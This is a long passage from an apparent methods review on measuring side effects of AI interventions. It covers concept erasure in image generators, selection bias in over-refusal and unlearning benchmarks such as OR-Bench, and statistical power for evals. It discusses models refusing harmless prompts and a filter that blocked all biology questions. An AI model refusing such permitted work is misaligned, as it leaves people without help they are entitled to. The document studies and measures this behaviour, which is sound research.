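The unrelated classes also can't distinguish between the methods. Amara and colleagues removed "cat" with five methods, and all five scored 100% on both the balloon and the house. On the wild cats, average accuracy ranged from 18% with Receler to 83% with AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

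Testing a single neighbour of the removed concept isn't enough, because the removal can affect different neighbours differently. After UCE removed "goat", accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37%, but accuracy on ibex, a wild goat, fell only from 46% to 40%. AdvUnlearn showed the opposite pattern, leaving sheep at 95% and ibex at 14%. Which method seems to do less damage therefore depends on which of the two animals is tested.

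### Whether the ranking of methods changes

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, tested the same six methods on distant classes and on near ones. The distant classes came from Imagenette, whose ten classes were chosen to be easy to tell apart. To test near classes, they erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds, and checked the five nearest neighbours of each.

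| Method | Distant classes | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 86% | 93% |
| Concept Ablation | 85% | 69% |
| SPM | 82% | 78% |
| Receler | 71% | 2% |
| ESD | 66% | 21% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 43% | 2% |

*Average accuracy on comparison classes over nine erased targets per column, calculated from the results of Thakral and colleagues.*

The unedited model scored 88% on the distant classes and at least 95% on the neighbours of the dogs and flowers. Receler looks moderately safe on the distant classes, where it scores higher than ESD, but it almost completely erases the neighbours. Concept Ablation and SPM also swap ranks between the two sets of classes. FADE scores highest on both sets, and Forget-Me-Not scores poorly on both.

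The distant column leaves out one target, the tench, because Receler's published figure for it, 7.66%, looks like a misprint. Receler's other nine figures are all between 64% and 78%. If 7.66% is correct, Receler's average falls to 64%, slightly below ESD's, and the two methods no longer swap ranks.

Besides distance, the two columns differ in their erased targets and their classifiers. Thakral and colleagues trained the classifiers for the second test to tell similar breeds and species apart, so a slightly inaccurate image of a Malinois, a Belgian sheepdog, can fail that test just by looking like another breed.

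FADE, the researchers' own method, had an advantage because during erasure it protects the target's five nearest neighbours, the same five that appear in the test. Thakral and colleagues therefore also tried up to 95 more distant neighbours that FADE hadn't protected, and accuracy stayed above 75%. So the protection extends beyond the five, though 93% may be too high a figure for neighbours in general.

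In EraseBench, how Receler compares with other methods depends on the kind of neighbour tested. On objects that look like the removed one, it scored 65%, about the same as AdvUnlearn (64%) and another method, MACE (66%). On members of the same category, such as guppies after "goldfish" was removed, it scored 37%, against 60% for AdvUnlearn and 67% for MACE.

UCE preserved neighbours best in EraseBench, but partly because it erased less. In the group of similar-looking objects, the target still appeared in 42% of UCE's images of it, compared with 8% for Receler. Concept Ablation also erased too little in the Imagenette test, where every picture of a French horn was still recognizable after the concept had supposedly been removed. A ranking of side effects means little unless the methods erase about equally well, because a method that does nothing has no side effects. *You Can't Have It Both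 Ways* (2026) points out that a more aggressive edit can spread the damage to neighbours.

Larger benchmarks make such comparisons easier but haven't produced a settled ranking of methods. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 target concepts and finds no method that is best on all its criteria. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve methods into one testing framework, but its public ranking covers only nudity removal.

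### Cups, saucers and wine glasses

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) use every object in their benchmark except the erased one as a comparison, and measure how far each is from the erased one. The benchmark, SEE, has 79 everyday objects, each described in 64 ways using combinations of size, colour and material. They generate four images for each of the resulting 5,056 prompts.

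One measure of the distance between prompts compares them using CLIP, a model that represents words and images as lists of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings. The other counts how many attributes must change to turn one prompt into another, so "red car" and "blue car" are one change apart.

Removing "cup" with any of four methods lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Across six methods, average accuracy over all the targets and all the prompts that should have been unaffected fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops on the prompts closest to the target. UCE, which did the least damage, lowered this average by 25 points and accuracy on wine glasses by 44. Thakral and colleagues also found more failures on comparison classes that were more similar to the target. ESD and Forget-Me-Not began to fail at 78% similarity,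 Receler at 80%, and SPM only beyond 90%.

Amara and colleagues also removed "cup", but their neighbour was "saucer". With UCE, accuracy on saucers fell from 87% to 80%, a loss of 7 points compared with 44 for wine glasses. The prompts and scoring differed between the studies, so the choice of neighbour may not explain the whole gap. Both choices are reasonable, because a wine glass is similar to a cup in use and shape, while a saucer is a different object that often appears with one.

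The average losses in SEE are surprisingly large, given that its list includes giraffes and broccoli and that Amara and colleagues found no loss on balloons and houses. The unusual prompts may partly explain this. Of the 64 prompts for each object, 54 combine two or three attributes, as in "small green wooden cup". Saha and colleagues crossed every size with every colour and material, the kind of design that Brunswik criticized, so the averages are a poor guide to what ordinary users would lose. But unusual prompts can also expose damage that no list of neighbours would include. For example, the models had trouble drawing a red clock after "large bed" was removed.

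Saha and colleagues also looked for a side effect called attribute leakage, where a description is applied to the wrong object. After they removed "bench" from a model, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Across prompts of this kind, the attribute appeared on the wrong object 35% of the time before erasure and 52% to 61% afterwards. A classifier that only checks for a bird would miss this error, no matter how many classes were tested.

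The third category, evasion, covers cases such as a model that still draws cars after "vehicle" has supposedly been erased. This is incomplete erasure, so it doesn't belong in a total of unintended losses.

### Who decides what counts as a neighbour

Thakral and colleagues chose comparison classes by measuring their similarity to the target. They generated images of every class, averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of the images in each class, and took the five classes closest to the target. For the German shepherd, these were the Malinois, Rottweiler, Norwegian elkhound, Labrador and golden retriever. They searched only a collection of dogs, so the list could not include a wolf.

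Amara and colleagues asked a language model for related concepts, and their list for "dog" includes wolf, fox, jackal and dhole (an Asian wild dog). People then checked that image generators could draw each concept well. This process can still produce poor matches, as the related concepts published for "emerald" are "diamond" and "violin".

Later papers tend to reuse a published list. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reuses the five neighbours of the German shepherd and reports 77.8% accuracy on them for its own method, compared with 75.3% for FADE. Five breeds around a single target are weak evidence for a difference that small. The neighbours were also identified from images made by an older version of Stable Diffusion, and other breeds might be closest in a different generator.

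Similarity alone doesn't determine whether a neighbouring concept should survive a removal. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and the answer depends on why someone wanted Van Gogh removed. EraseBench lists "weapon" as a concept to keep after "gun" is removed, but a company that removed guns for safety might be glad to lose other weapons too. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) avoids this problem by using "camera" as a neighbour of "gun", since hardly anyone removing guns would want to lose cameras. Developers should decide which concepts ought to survive before they see the results, or they may be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing loss as intended.

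People and classifiers can also disagree about whether a neighbouring concept has survived. Thakral and colleagues showed 40 participants images of the three nearest neighbours of each target. The participants accepted 38% of Forget-Me-Not's neighbour images, while the classifier had accepted only 2% over five neighbours. For FADE, the participants accepted 70% and the classifier 93%. The participants and the classifier both ranked Receler last.

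An image can also remain recognizable but get worse. In EraseBench, the erasure method UCE reduced the classifier's accuracy on objects that look similar to the erased one only from 85% to 83%. But when 11 people compared images of such objects from before and after erasure, they generally preferred the quality of the earlier images and found fewer distortions in them.

Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, object to choosing neighbours by assumed similarity at all, because the test then can't find damage anywhere else. They propose removing every item on a list in turn and testing all the others. They did this for 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene, using three methods, which took 900 altered models and 360,000 images. They also measured similarity in four ways, based on names, images, the model's internal activity and shared traits, so that researchers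 can check which of these, if any, predicts the damage. (A programming mistake gave the before and after images of people and scenes different random starting points, so the dog results are the most reliable.)

Testing how the removal of each concept on a list affects all the others still misses damage to anything off the list, such as cars when the list contains only dog breeds. Benitez Pereira and colleagues also require the original model to draw every item equally well, which makes comparisons fairer but may exclude some of the most fragile classes. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time, got worse whichever concept was removed. They were vulnerable because the model already drew them poorly, regardless of their distance from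 the target.

A developer could therefore report separate results for neighbours of the removed concept picked by more than one measure, things the model already draws poorly, and a sample of ordinary requests. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) does part of this by scoring concepts from the target's own domain separately from 5,000 general image captions.

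## Avoiding prompts picked by how a model answered them

Before measuring a side effect, researchers often run a large pool of candidate prompts through a model and keep only those that got a certain kind of answer. A team studying over-refusal keeps the harmless prompts that the model refused, because models answer most harmless prompts and a test full of those would show almost no over-refusal. A team studying unlearning keeps the questions that the model answered correctly, because unlearning can't remove knowledge the model never had. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a mismatch between the chosen targets and the model's knowledge distorts measures of forgetting.

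Filtering prompts by a model's answers causes problems when the team also uses those answers as its baseline. This is *selection on the outcome*: choosing prompts by how a model answered them and then measuring answers to the same prompts.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. The prompts that a model refused on one occasion include some that it nearly always refuses and others that it usually answers but happened to refuse. If researchers ask them all again, the model will answer most of the second group, and the refusal rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed. This is *regression to the mean*. Similarly, students who come top in an exam tend to do a little worse in the next one, because luck helped some of them the first time.

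### How large the bias is

Suppose a model refuses prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently each time. A team asks every prompt once and keeps the ones that the model refuses. The chance that it keeps prompt $i$ is $p_i$, and the chance that it keeps the prompt and the model then refuses it again is $p_i^2$. Averaging over the pool, the refusal rate on asking the kept prompts again is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

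where $E$ is the average over all prompts in the pool and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much prompts differ in their chance of refusal. If all prompts had the same chance, the variance would be zero and the rate would fall all the way back to the pool's average. If the model always refused some prompts and never refused the others, the rate would stay at 100%.

Most pools lie in between, and a *beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe them. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its average is $a/(a+b)$. The parameters act like counts of earlier refusals and earlier answers, so one more refusal adds 1 to $a$. When the kept prompts are asked again, the model therefore refuses them at a rate of $(a+1)/(a+b+1)$.

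In an invented pool of harmless prompts, the model's chance of refusing each prompt follows Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has an average of 10%. About half the prompts have a refusal chance below 5%, and fewer than 2% have one above 50%. The second pool consists of factual questions, and the model's chance of answering each correctly follows Beta(4, 2), which has an average of 67%.

| | Harmless prompts, kept if refused | Factual questions, kept if correct |
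|---|---|---|
| True rate in the whole pool | 10% | 67% |
| Rate on kept prompts when chosen | 100% | 100% |
| Rate on kept prompts when asked again | 25% | 71% |
| Apparent effect of doing nothing | −75 points | −29 points |
| Rate on discarded prompts when asked again | 8% | 57% |

*Refusal rates in the first column, rates of correct answers in the second.*

An intervention that does nothing seems to reduce over-refusal by 75 points in the first pool, and a harmless one seems to lower knowledge by 29 points in the second. The changes that would offset these apparent effects are in the discarded prompts. The model gets 57% of the discarded questions right on the second try, which exactly offsets its new mistakes on the kept ones. A comparison over the whole pool would show no change.

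The measured rate also can only fall, because it starts at 100%. Suppose refusal training turns a fifth of the model's answers into refusals. In the first pool, the true refusal rate rises from 10% to 28%. On the kept prompts, the rate after training is 40%, so a team that compares it with the original 100% will report that refusal training cut over-refusal by 60 points.

### When the bias is smaller

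The bias depends on how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once in the five attempts for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

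Setting the temperature to zero removes much, but not all, of the variation. Larsen attributes the rest to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

These figures may be too low for over-refusal, because most of the prompts were plainly harmful and the models refused them consistently. Answers varied more on prompts where the models sometimes complied. Models probably give such mixed responses more often to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

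Deterministic answers can also hide a related problem. If a model is close to switching between refusing and answering a prompt, any small change to the model may switch its response. An intervention with no overall tendency to increase or reduce refusals would cause about as many switches in each direction, but a team that had kept only refused prompts would see only the switches from refusal to answer.

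Running each prompt many times reduces the influence of luck on the result. In the pool of harmless prompts above, if the model refuses a prompt 8 times out of 10, the expected refusal rate on further attempts is (0.5 + 8)/(5 + 10), or 57%. If it refuses 80 times out of 100, the expected rate is 77%, close to the 80% observed.

Another option is to choose prompts based on other models' answers. Luck in those answers is unrelated to luck in the tested model's answers, so this selection won't make the tested model's scores regress to the mean when they are compared before and after safety training. But the test set will still reflect the weaknesses of the models used to choose the prompts.

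### Which models shaped OR-Bench's hard set

For example, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built its hard set of alarming but harmless prompts by keeping those that at least three large models had refused, then choosing about a thousand of them at random. The paper names six such models, including Llama-2-70b, Claude-3-opus and Gemini-1.5-pro.

| Model | Named as a filter | Refused in full collection | Refused in hard set |
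|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude-3-haiku | No | 20.9% | 96.2% |
| Llama-2-7b | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-2-70b | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude-3-opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |

*Results from Cui and colleagues.*

GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused almost four times as much of the full collection as Claude-3-opus did, but far less of the hard set. Llama-2-70b also refused less of the full collection than the smaller Llama-2 model did, but more of the hard set. Cui and colleagues suggest that the way they built the hard set may explain this. They scored the full collection with a keyword search and the hard set with GPT-4, but the two methods usually agreed to within a few points.

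Filtering prompts by model responses can also affect results for models that weren't used as filters. Claude-3-haiku wasn't a filter, but it refused 96% of the hard set. It belongs to the same family as Claude-3-opus, and similar training probably gave the two models similar weaknesses.

Three of the filtering models, Llama-2-70b, Claude-3-opus and Gemini-1.5-pro, had particular influence on the hard set. They refused 96%, 91% and 88% of its prompts, respectively, so at least 75% of the prompts must have been refused by all three. The hard set therefore consists largely of prompts that these models refused in 2024. If a developer's refusal training makes a new model refuse questions about tax law, which none of the three refused, the hard set will contain few prompts that could reveal the problem.

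Luck seems to matter little here. When Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the refusal rate on the hard set fell from 96.2% to 95.5% for Claude-3-haiku and from 87.4% to 85.5% for Llama-2-7b. Models with rates this high must refuse most of the prompts nearly every time.

Filtering by refusals also concentrates labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their check for harmlessness may really be harmful. Suppose the filter keeps 90% of those, since models tend to refuse harmful prompts, but only 5% of the harmless ones. Then about a quarter of the hard set would be harmful prompts that a model ought to refuse. The 90% and 5% are invented, but the filter clearly raises the share of harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set might include toxic or debatable prompts. They also describe its refusal rates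 as "amplified" and recommend the full collection as a better guide to normal use.

### Questions the model already knew

Researchers who study unlearning often select test questions that a model answered correctly. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could forget 200 famous people without losing related facts. For example, a model that had forgotten Stephen King should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those that the small model LLaMA3 8B answered correctly.

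They then measured the baseline separately instead of assuming it was 100%. On the related facts, the chat version of LLaMA3 scored 90.7 out of 100 before unlearning and 79.0 after one version of gradient ascent, a loss of 11.7 points. Measured from 100, the loss would have been 21 points, almost twice as large. (Some of the gap between 90.7 and 100 may come from the scoring, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.)

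The questions still favour what LLaMA3 knows, and the test includes no facts that Phi-3 knew and LLaMA3 didn't. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored only 58.3 on the same related facts before unlearning, so its score had less room to fall. The same method lowered Phi-3's score by 8.1 points and LLaMA3's by 11.7, but as shares of their starting scores the losses are nearly equal, at 14% and 13%.

Filtering separately for each model avoids that problem but creates another. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that change a single fact in a model, such as who someone's sibling is. Some of its questions check facts that should stay the same, such as who the person's mother is. The study scored only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded.

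This filtering left 29% of the questions about recently added facts for GPT-2, an early language model, and 55% for the much larger GPT-3. For facts about popular subjects, the figures were 71% and 94%. Cohen and colleagues found that one editing method did better on larger models, but each model was tested on a different set of questions. Comparisons between editing methods have a similar weakness, because each method was tested only on the edits it had made successfully.

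After edits with three different methods, GPT-2 correctly answered only 34% to 39% of the questions about unchanged facts. It had answered all of them correctly before, so its accuracy appears to have fallen by more than 60 points. That drop is too large to dismiss as regression to the mean without strong evidence, but asking the unedited model the same questions again would show whether a few of those points were due to luck.

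A filter can also use answers from both versions of a model. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) tested a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, and kept only the questions that either the original or the unlearned model got right, but not both. This suited its purpose of auditing whether apparently lost knowledge was still in the model. But the filtered test couldn't measure how much unlearning had changed the model, because it left out every question on which the two versions scored the same. If unlearning had changed the score on 30 questions out of 1,000, the filtered test would contain only those 30 and show a change on all of them.

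Some researchers count losses and gains separately, so that they can't cancel out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they count how many questions go from right to wrong after further training and, separately, how many go from wrong to right. They recognize that guessing inflates both counts. Two models that guess at random on two-choice questions would show 25% "forgetting", because the first is right half the time and the second is then wrong half the time. To correct the count of losses, they subtract

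$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})$$

where $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options per question.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer and always gives it, or guesses evenly among the options. Many questions fall between these extremes. In the invented pool of factual questions, the same model would answer 19% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and incorrectly on the second. If each question had four options, the correction would subtract about 4 points and leave 15% as apparent forgetting. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so their figures may include some of this variation.

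Like *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), other work reports the uncorrected count. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that 6.1% to 16% of the questions a base model had answered correctly could be answered incorrectly after further training. A second run of the base model would show how many such errors to expect without the further training.

### Keeping the filter and removing the bias

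The simplest remedy is to use the first answers only for filtering and collect new ones for the baseline. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested whether adding an alarming word to a prompt increases refusals. They chose 321 harmful prompts that the model refused no more than 80% of the time, then generated new answers to both the unmodified and modified prompts. If they had used the first answers as the baseline, regression to the mean could have raised the refusal rate even if the added word had no effect, since some of the chosen prompts would have had unusually few refusals the first time.

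Collecting fresh answers corrects the comparison but doesn't make the kept prompts representative. In the pool of harmless prompts, the new baseline would be 25%, still above the pool's true rate of 10%.

If the original answers have to serve as the baseline, the team can measure the bias by running the unchanged model a second time and treating the result as if it came after an intervention. In the pool of factual questions, this second run would show a loss of 29 points. If the real intervention showed a loss of 35 points on the same questions, only about 6 of those points would be due to the intervention. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping unimportant words, which moved refusals by at most 2 points.

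When answers are deterministic, rerunning the unchanged model will mostly produce the same answers, so a rerun can't show how many borderline prompts would be answered differently after a small change to the model. A model given the same amount of training on unrelated material is a more informative comparison.

Filtering prompts with a separate model, preferably one from a different family, also protects the comparison. Filtering with several very different models reduces the influence of any one model's weaknesses, although OR-Bench shows that three models can still dominate the result when three refusals are required.

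Whichever filter a team uses, it should finalize the list of prompts before it sees any answers from the altered model. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) showed that choosing test items after seeing the results can support opposite conclusions. From data on how well people recognized 1,081 spoken words through background noise, they could pick sets of 50 common and 50 rare words that made common words seem easier to recognize, and other sets of the same size that made them seem harder. They did the same for two other properties of words, even while keeping the sets closely matched on the properties already examined. They were searching for extremes on purpose, but a team that drops "uninformative" prompts after seeing its results can skew them in the same way without meaning to.

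Researchers should also report how many prompts they discarded, as Cohen and colleagues do. The audit of unlearning began one test by removing questions the model had got wrong, which left 16 questions. A reader who knows that number will put little weight on small differences.

The discarded prompts are worth sampling too. In the pool of harmless prompts, the team keeps 10% and discards 90%. If it tests a random sample of the discarded ones and finds a refusal rate of 8.3%, it can recover the rate for the whole pool:

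$$0.1 \times 25 + 0.9 \times 8.3 \approx 10\%$$

About 7.5 of those 10 points come from prompts the filter discarded. The same weighting works for a side effect, as long as the team measures the change separately on the kept prompts and the sample of discarded ones.

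## Deciding how many prompts, wordings and repeated answers to use

If a team can collect 500 answers from each version of a model, asking 500 prompts once each gives a far more precise result than asking 5 prompts 100 times each, and takes about the same amount of compute.

Suppose the team draws $m$ prompts at random from the target population and collects $n$ answers to each from both versions. The variance of the measured average effect is

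$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{mn}$$

$\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the prompt-level effects, which is large when the intervention changes answers to some prompts much more than others. $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same prompt, and the 2 appears because both versions contribute this noise. The standard error is the square root of the expression. The prompts' baselines cancel, so they don't appear.

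For example, if $\sigma_\Delta$ is 1 and $\sigma_a$ is 2, asking five prompts 100 times each gives a variance of 1/5 + 8/500, or 0.216, while asking 500 prompts once each gives 1/500 + 8/500, or 0.018.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.13 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same five prompts barely reduces the standard error. Repeated answers shrink only the variance among answers to the same prompt, so with five prompts the standard error cannot fall below $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

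For a fixed number of answers, then, more prompts are always better. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as getting one answer from each version, the best number of repeats is

$$n = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2}}$$

The values above and a cost ratio of 50 give 20 answers per prompt. A developer who can draw prompts from usage records at almost no cost should usually use each prompt only once.

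### The smallest effect a test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same variance to work out how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size $\delta$, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, a team needs

$$m = 7.85 \times \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2 + 2\sigma_a^2/n}{\delta^2}$$

The chance of detecting a real effect is called *power*. In the invented example of Teams A and B, refusal training moved each prompt's refusal rate 30 points up or down from 50%. If another intervention's effects varied as much but raised refusals by 5 points on average, a team would need about 1,570 prompts asked once each, or 410 asked ten times each, to detect that increase. Even with unlimited repeats, it would need 283 prompts.

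In one example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference between two models. He assumes no answer noise and a standard deviation of 33 points for the differences on single questions, and gets 969. He derives the 33 points from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between models, but those assumptions give 29 points, and about 730 questions. Many of the test sets that researchers use for side effects are too small to detect a 3-point change by either calculation.

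Psychologists have studied the same limit in experiments where a sample of people responds to a sample of materials. As the number of people grows, statistical power typically approaches a ceiling below 100%. The materials set that ceiling, and it can be low when there are few of them. For language models, repeated answers take the place of extra people. If effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points and the true average is a rise of 15, a study with 20 prompts will detect the rise only a little over half the time, even with unlimited answers.

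The same work recommends that a replication use new materials, and often more of them. Psychology's literature on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals, rested almost entirely on one set of materials that later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

### How much prompts and answers vary in practice

To use these formulas, a team needs realistic values for the two standard deviations. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, give an unusually full breakdown of the variation in one creative task. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, collected 100 answers per prompt from each model, and scored the originality and number of the ideas.

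| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers | 10.6% | 33.7% |

*Shares from Haase and colleagues. The 10.8% is what remains after the other three.*

The 36.4% for prompts cancels when two models answer the same prompts. The comparison depends on how much the gap between the models changes from prompt to prompt, which is shown in the pairings row. For originality, the pairings contribute slightly more variance than a single answer does, so a few repeats would be enough. For the number of ideas, answer noise is about three times as large, so repeats beyond the first few would still help.

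These shares are little help in judging how much *requests* differ, because all ten prompts make the same request. Five of them add a strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Another four make small changes to the phrasing, format, order or spelling, and these changes had no significant effect on originality. The models also came from different companies, so they probably differ from each other more than a single model differs before and after safety training.

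In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. Random variation in the models' answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from random variation in answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs compared on a set of 500 programming tasks. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error by roughly three quarters.

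This is a good argument for repeats when the set of questions is fixed and the two models are similar. But Wang studied only tests of correctness, and notes that the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Some side effects vary much more from question to question. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every high-school biology question in one test and none of the mathematics questions. If a filter blocks the same questions every time, repeats add no information, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

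Larsen's test of harmful prompts provides the best evidence on how many answers to collect per prompt when measuring refusals. Across all 20 runs at different temperatures, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and up to ten when mixing temperatures.

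That is sensible advice for a team that needs the right label for each prompt, perhaps to decide which refusals to fix. A team that only wants the average can accept that some labels will be wrong by chance and spend the money on more prompts. It could also repeat only the kinds of prompt that tend to get inconsistent answers. When Larsen looked more closely at Llama, 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed. The figure was 22% for hacking and zero for self-harm.

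Some measurements of safety use very few prompts. *RAS* (2026) measures refusal from a model's internal activity, and its main experiments use 11 safe prompts, 11 unsafe ones and 11 "jailbreaks", which are meant to get around refusals. When the researchers drew samples of various sizes from pools of 200 prompts, larger samples gave steadier averages, especially for jailbreaks, which differed most from one another. They describe 11 as a compromise between steadiness and cost. A test with 200 independent prompts would have a standard error about a quarter as large as a test with 11.

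The variance formula also leaves out variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small models on harmless instructions, which made them more willing to answer dangerous requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on the same 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random variation in the answers alone would give each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so the seed probably accounts for much of the gap.

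A developer about to release one particular model can ignore variation between training runs, because only that model matters. But a paper that claims a training *method* has a certain side effect needs several training runs, for the same reason that it needs several prompts.

### Ten paraphrases are not ten requests

Developers can cheaply enlarge a test set by having a language model reword each request. The rewordings help to show whether a result depends on phrasing, but they share a subject, a purpose and usually a level of apparent danger. Statisticians call them *nested* in the request. With $m$ requests, $w$ wordings of each and $n$ answers to each wording, the variance becomes

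$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{mw} + \frac{2\sigma_a^2}{mwn}$$

where $\sigma_R$ describes how much the effect differs between requests and $\sigma_W$ how much it differs between wordings of one request. Extra wordings do nothing for the part that comes from requests, just as extra answers did nothing for the part that came from prompts.

$\sigma_W$ seems to depend on the task. Small rewordings hardly mattered for the plastic bottle, but replacing one alarming word changed refusals by several points. Lin (2026) collects more dramatic cases in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. Models' moral judgements shifted when a label changed from "Case 1" to "(A)", and GPT-4's accuracy on a test of false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. The second edit changes the situation as well as the words, so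 it is better to count it as a new question.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much relying on variants makes test scores less stable, using the GSM-Symbolic maths problems and one small model. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates.

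The usual correction for this is the *design effect*, which is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

$$1 + (V-1)\rho$$

$V$ is the number of variants per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between problems from the same template. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so ten variants of each template give a design effect of about 7.7, and the 100 problems provide only as much information as about 13 unrelated ones. Going from five variants to ten lowers the standard deviation by 2%. Paraphrases might be even more correlated, since these variants had different numbers.

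Some groups are less uniform. Qiu also studied programming tasks from 12 software projects, where $\rho$ was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. These figures describe the scores of single models, but a team studying a side effect needs the correlation between the effects on individual prompts, which could be higher or lower.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which take the overlap from the data. For a comparison of two versions of a model, let $d_{ic}$ be the change on wording $i$ of request $c$, $\bar d$ the average change and $N$ the total number of wordings. Then

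$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The calculation adds up the deviations within each request before squaring them. If the wordings of a request vary independently, their deviations mostly cancel. If all ten wordings move together, the deviations add up, and the standard error is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the ordinary one, which is the same standard error that ten requests with one wording each would give.

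Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and tripled it on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does these calculations, so teams have little reason to leave them out.

Clustering is much less reliable with few requests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize Miller's approach for relying on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. In their simulations, both ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow when the test was small. They recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

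Qiu's results suggest the same conclusion. Here the clustered method resamples whole templates from the test, and each figure is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true score.

| Templates | Variants of each | Ordinary interval | Clustered interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
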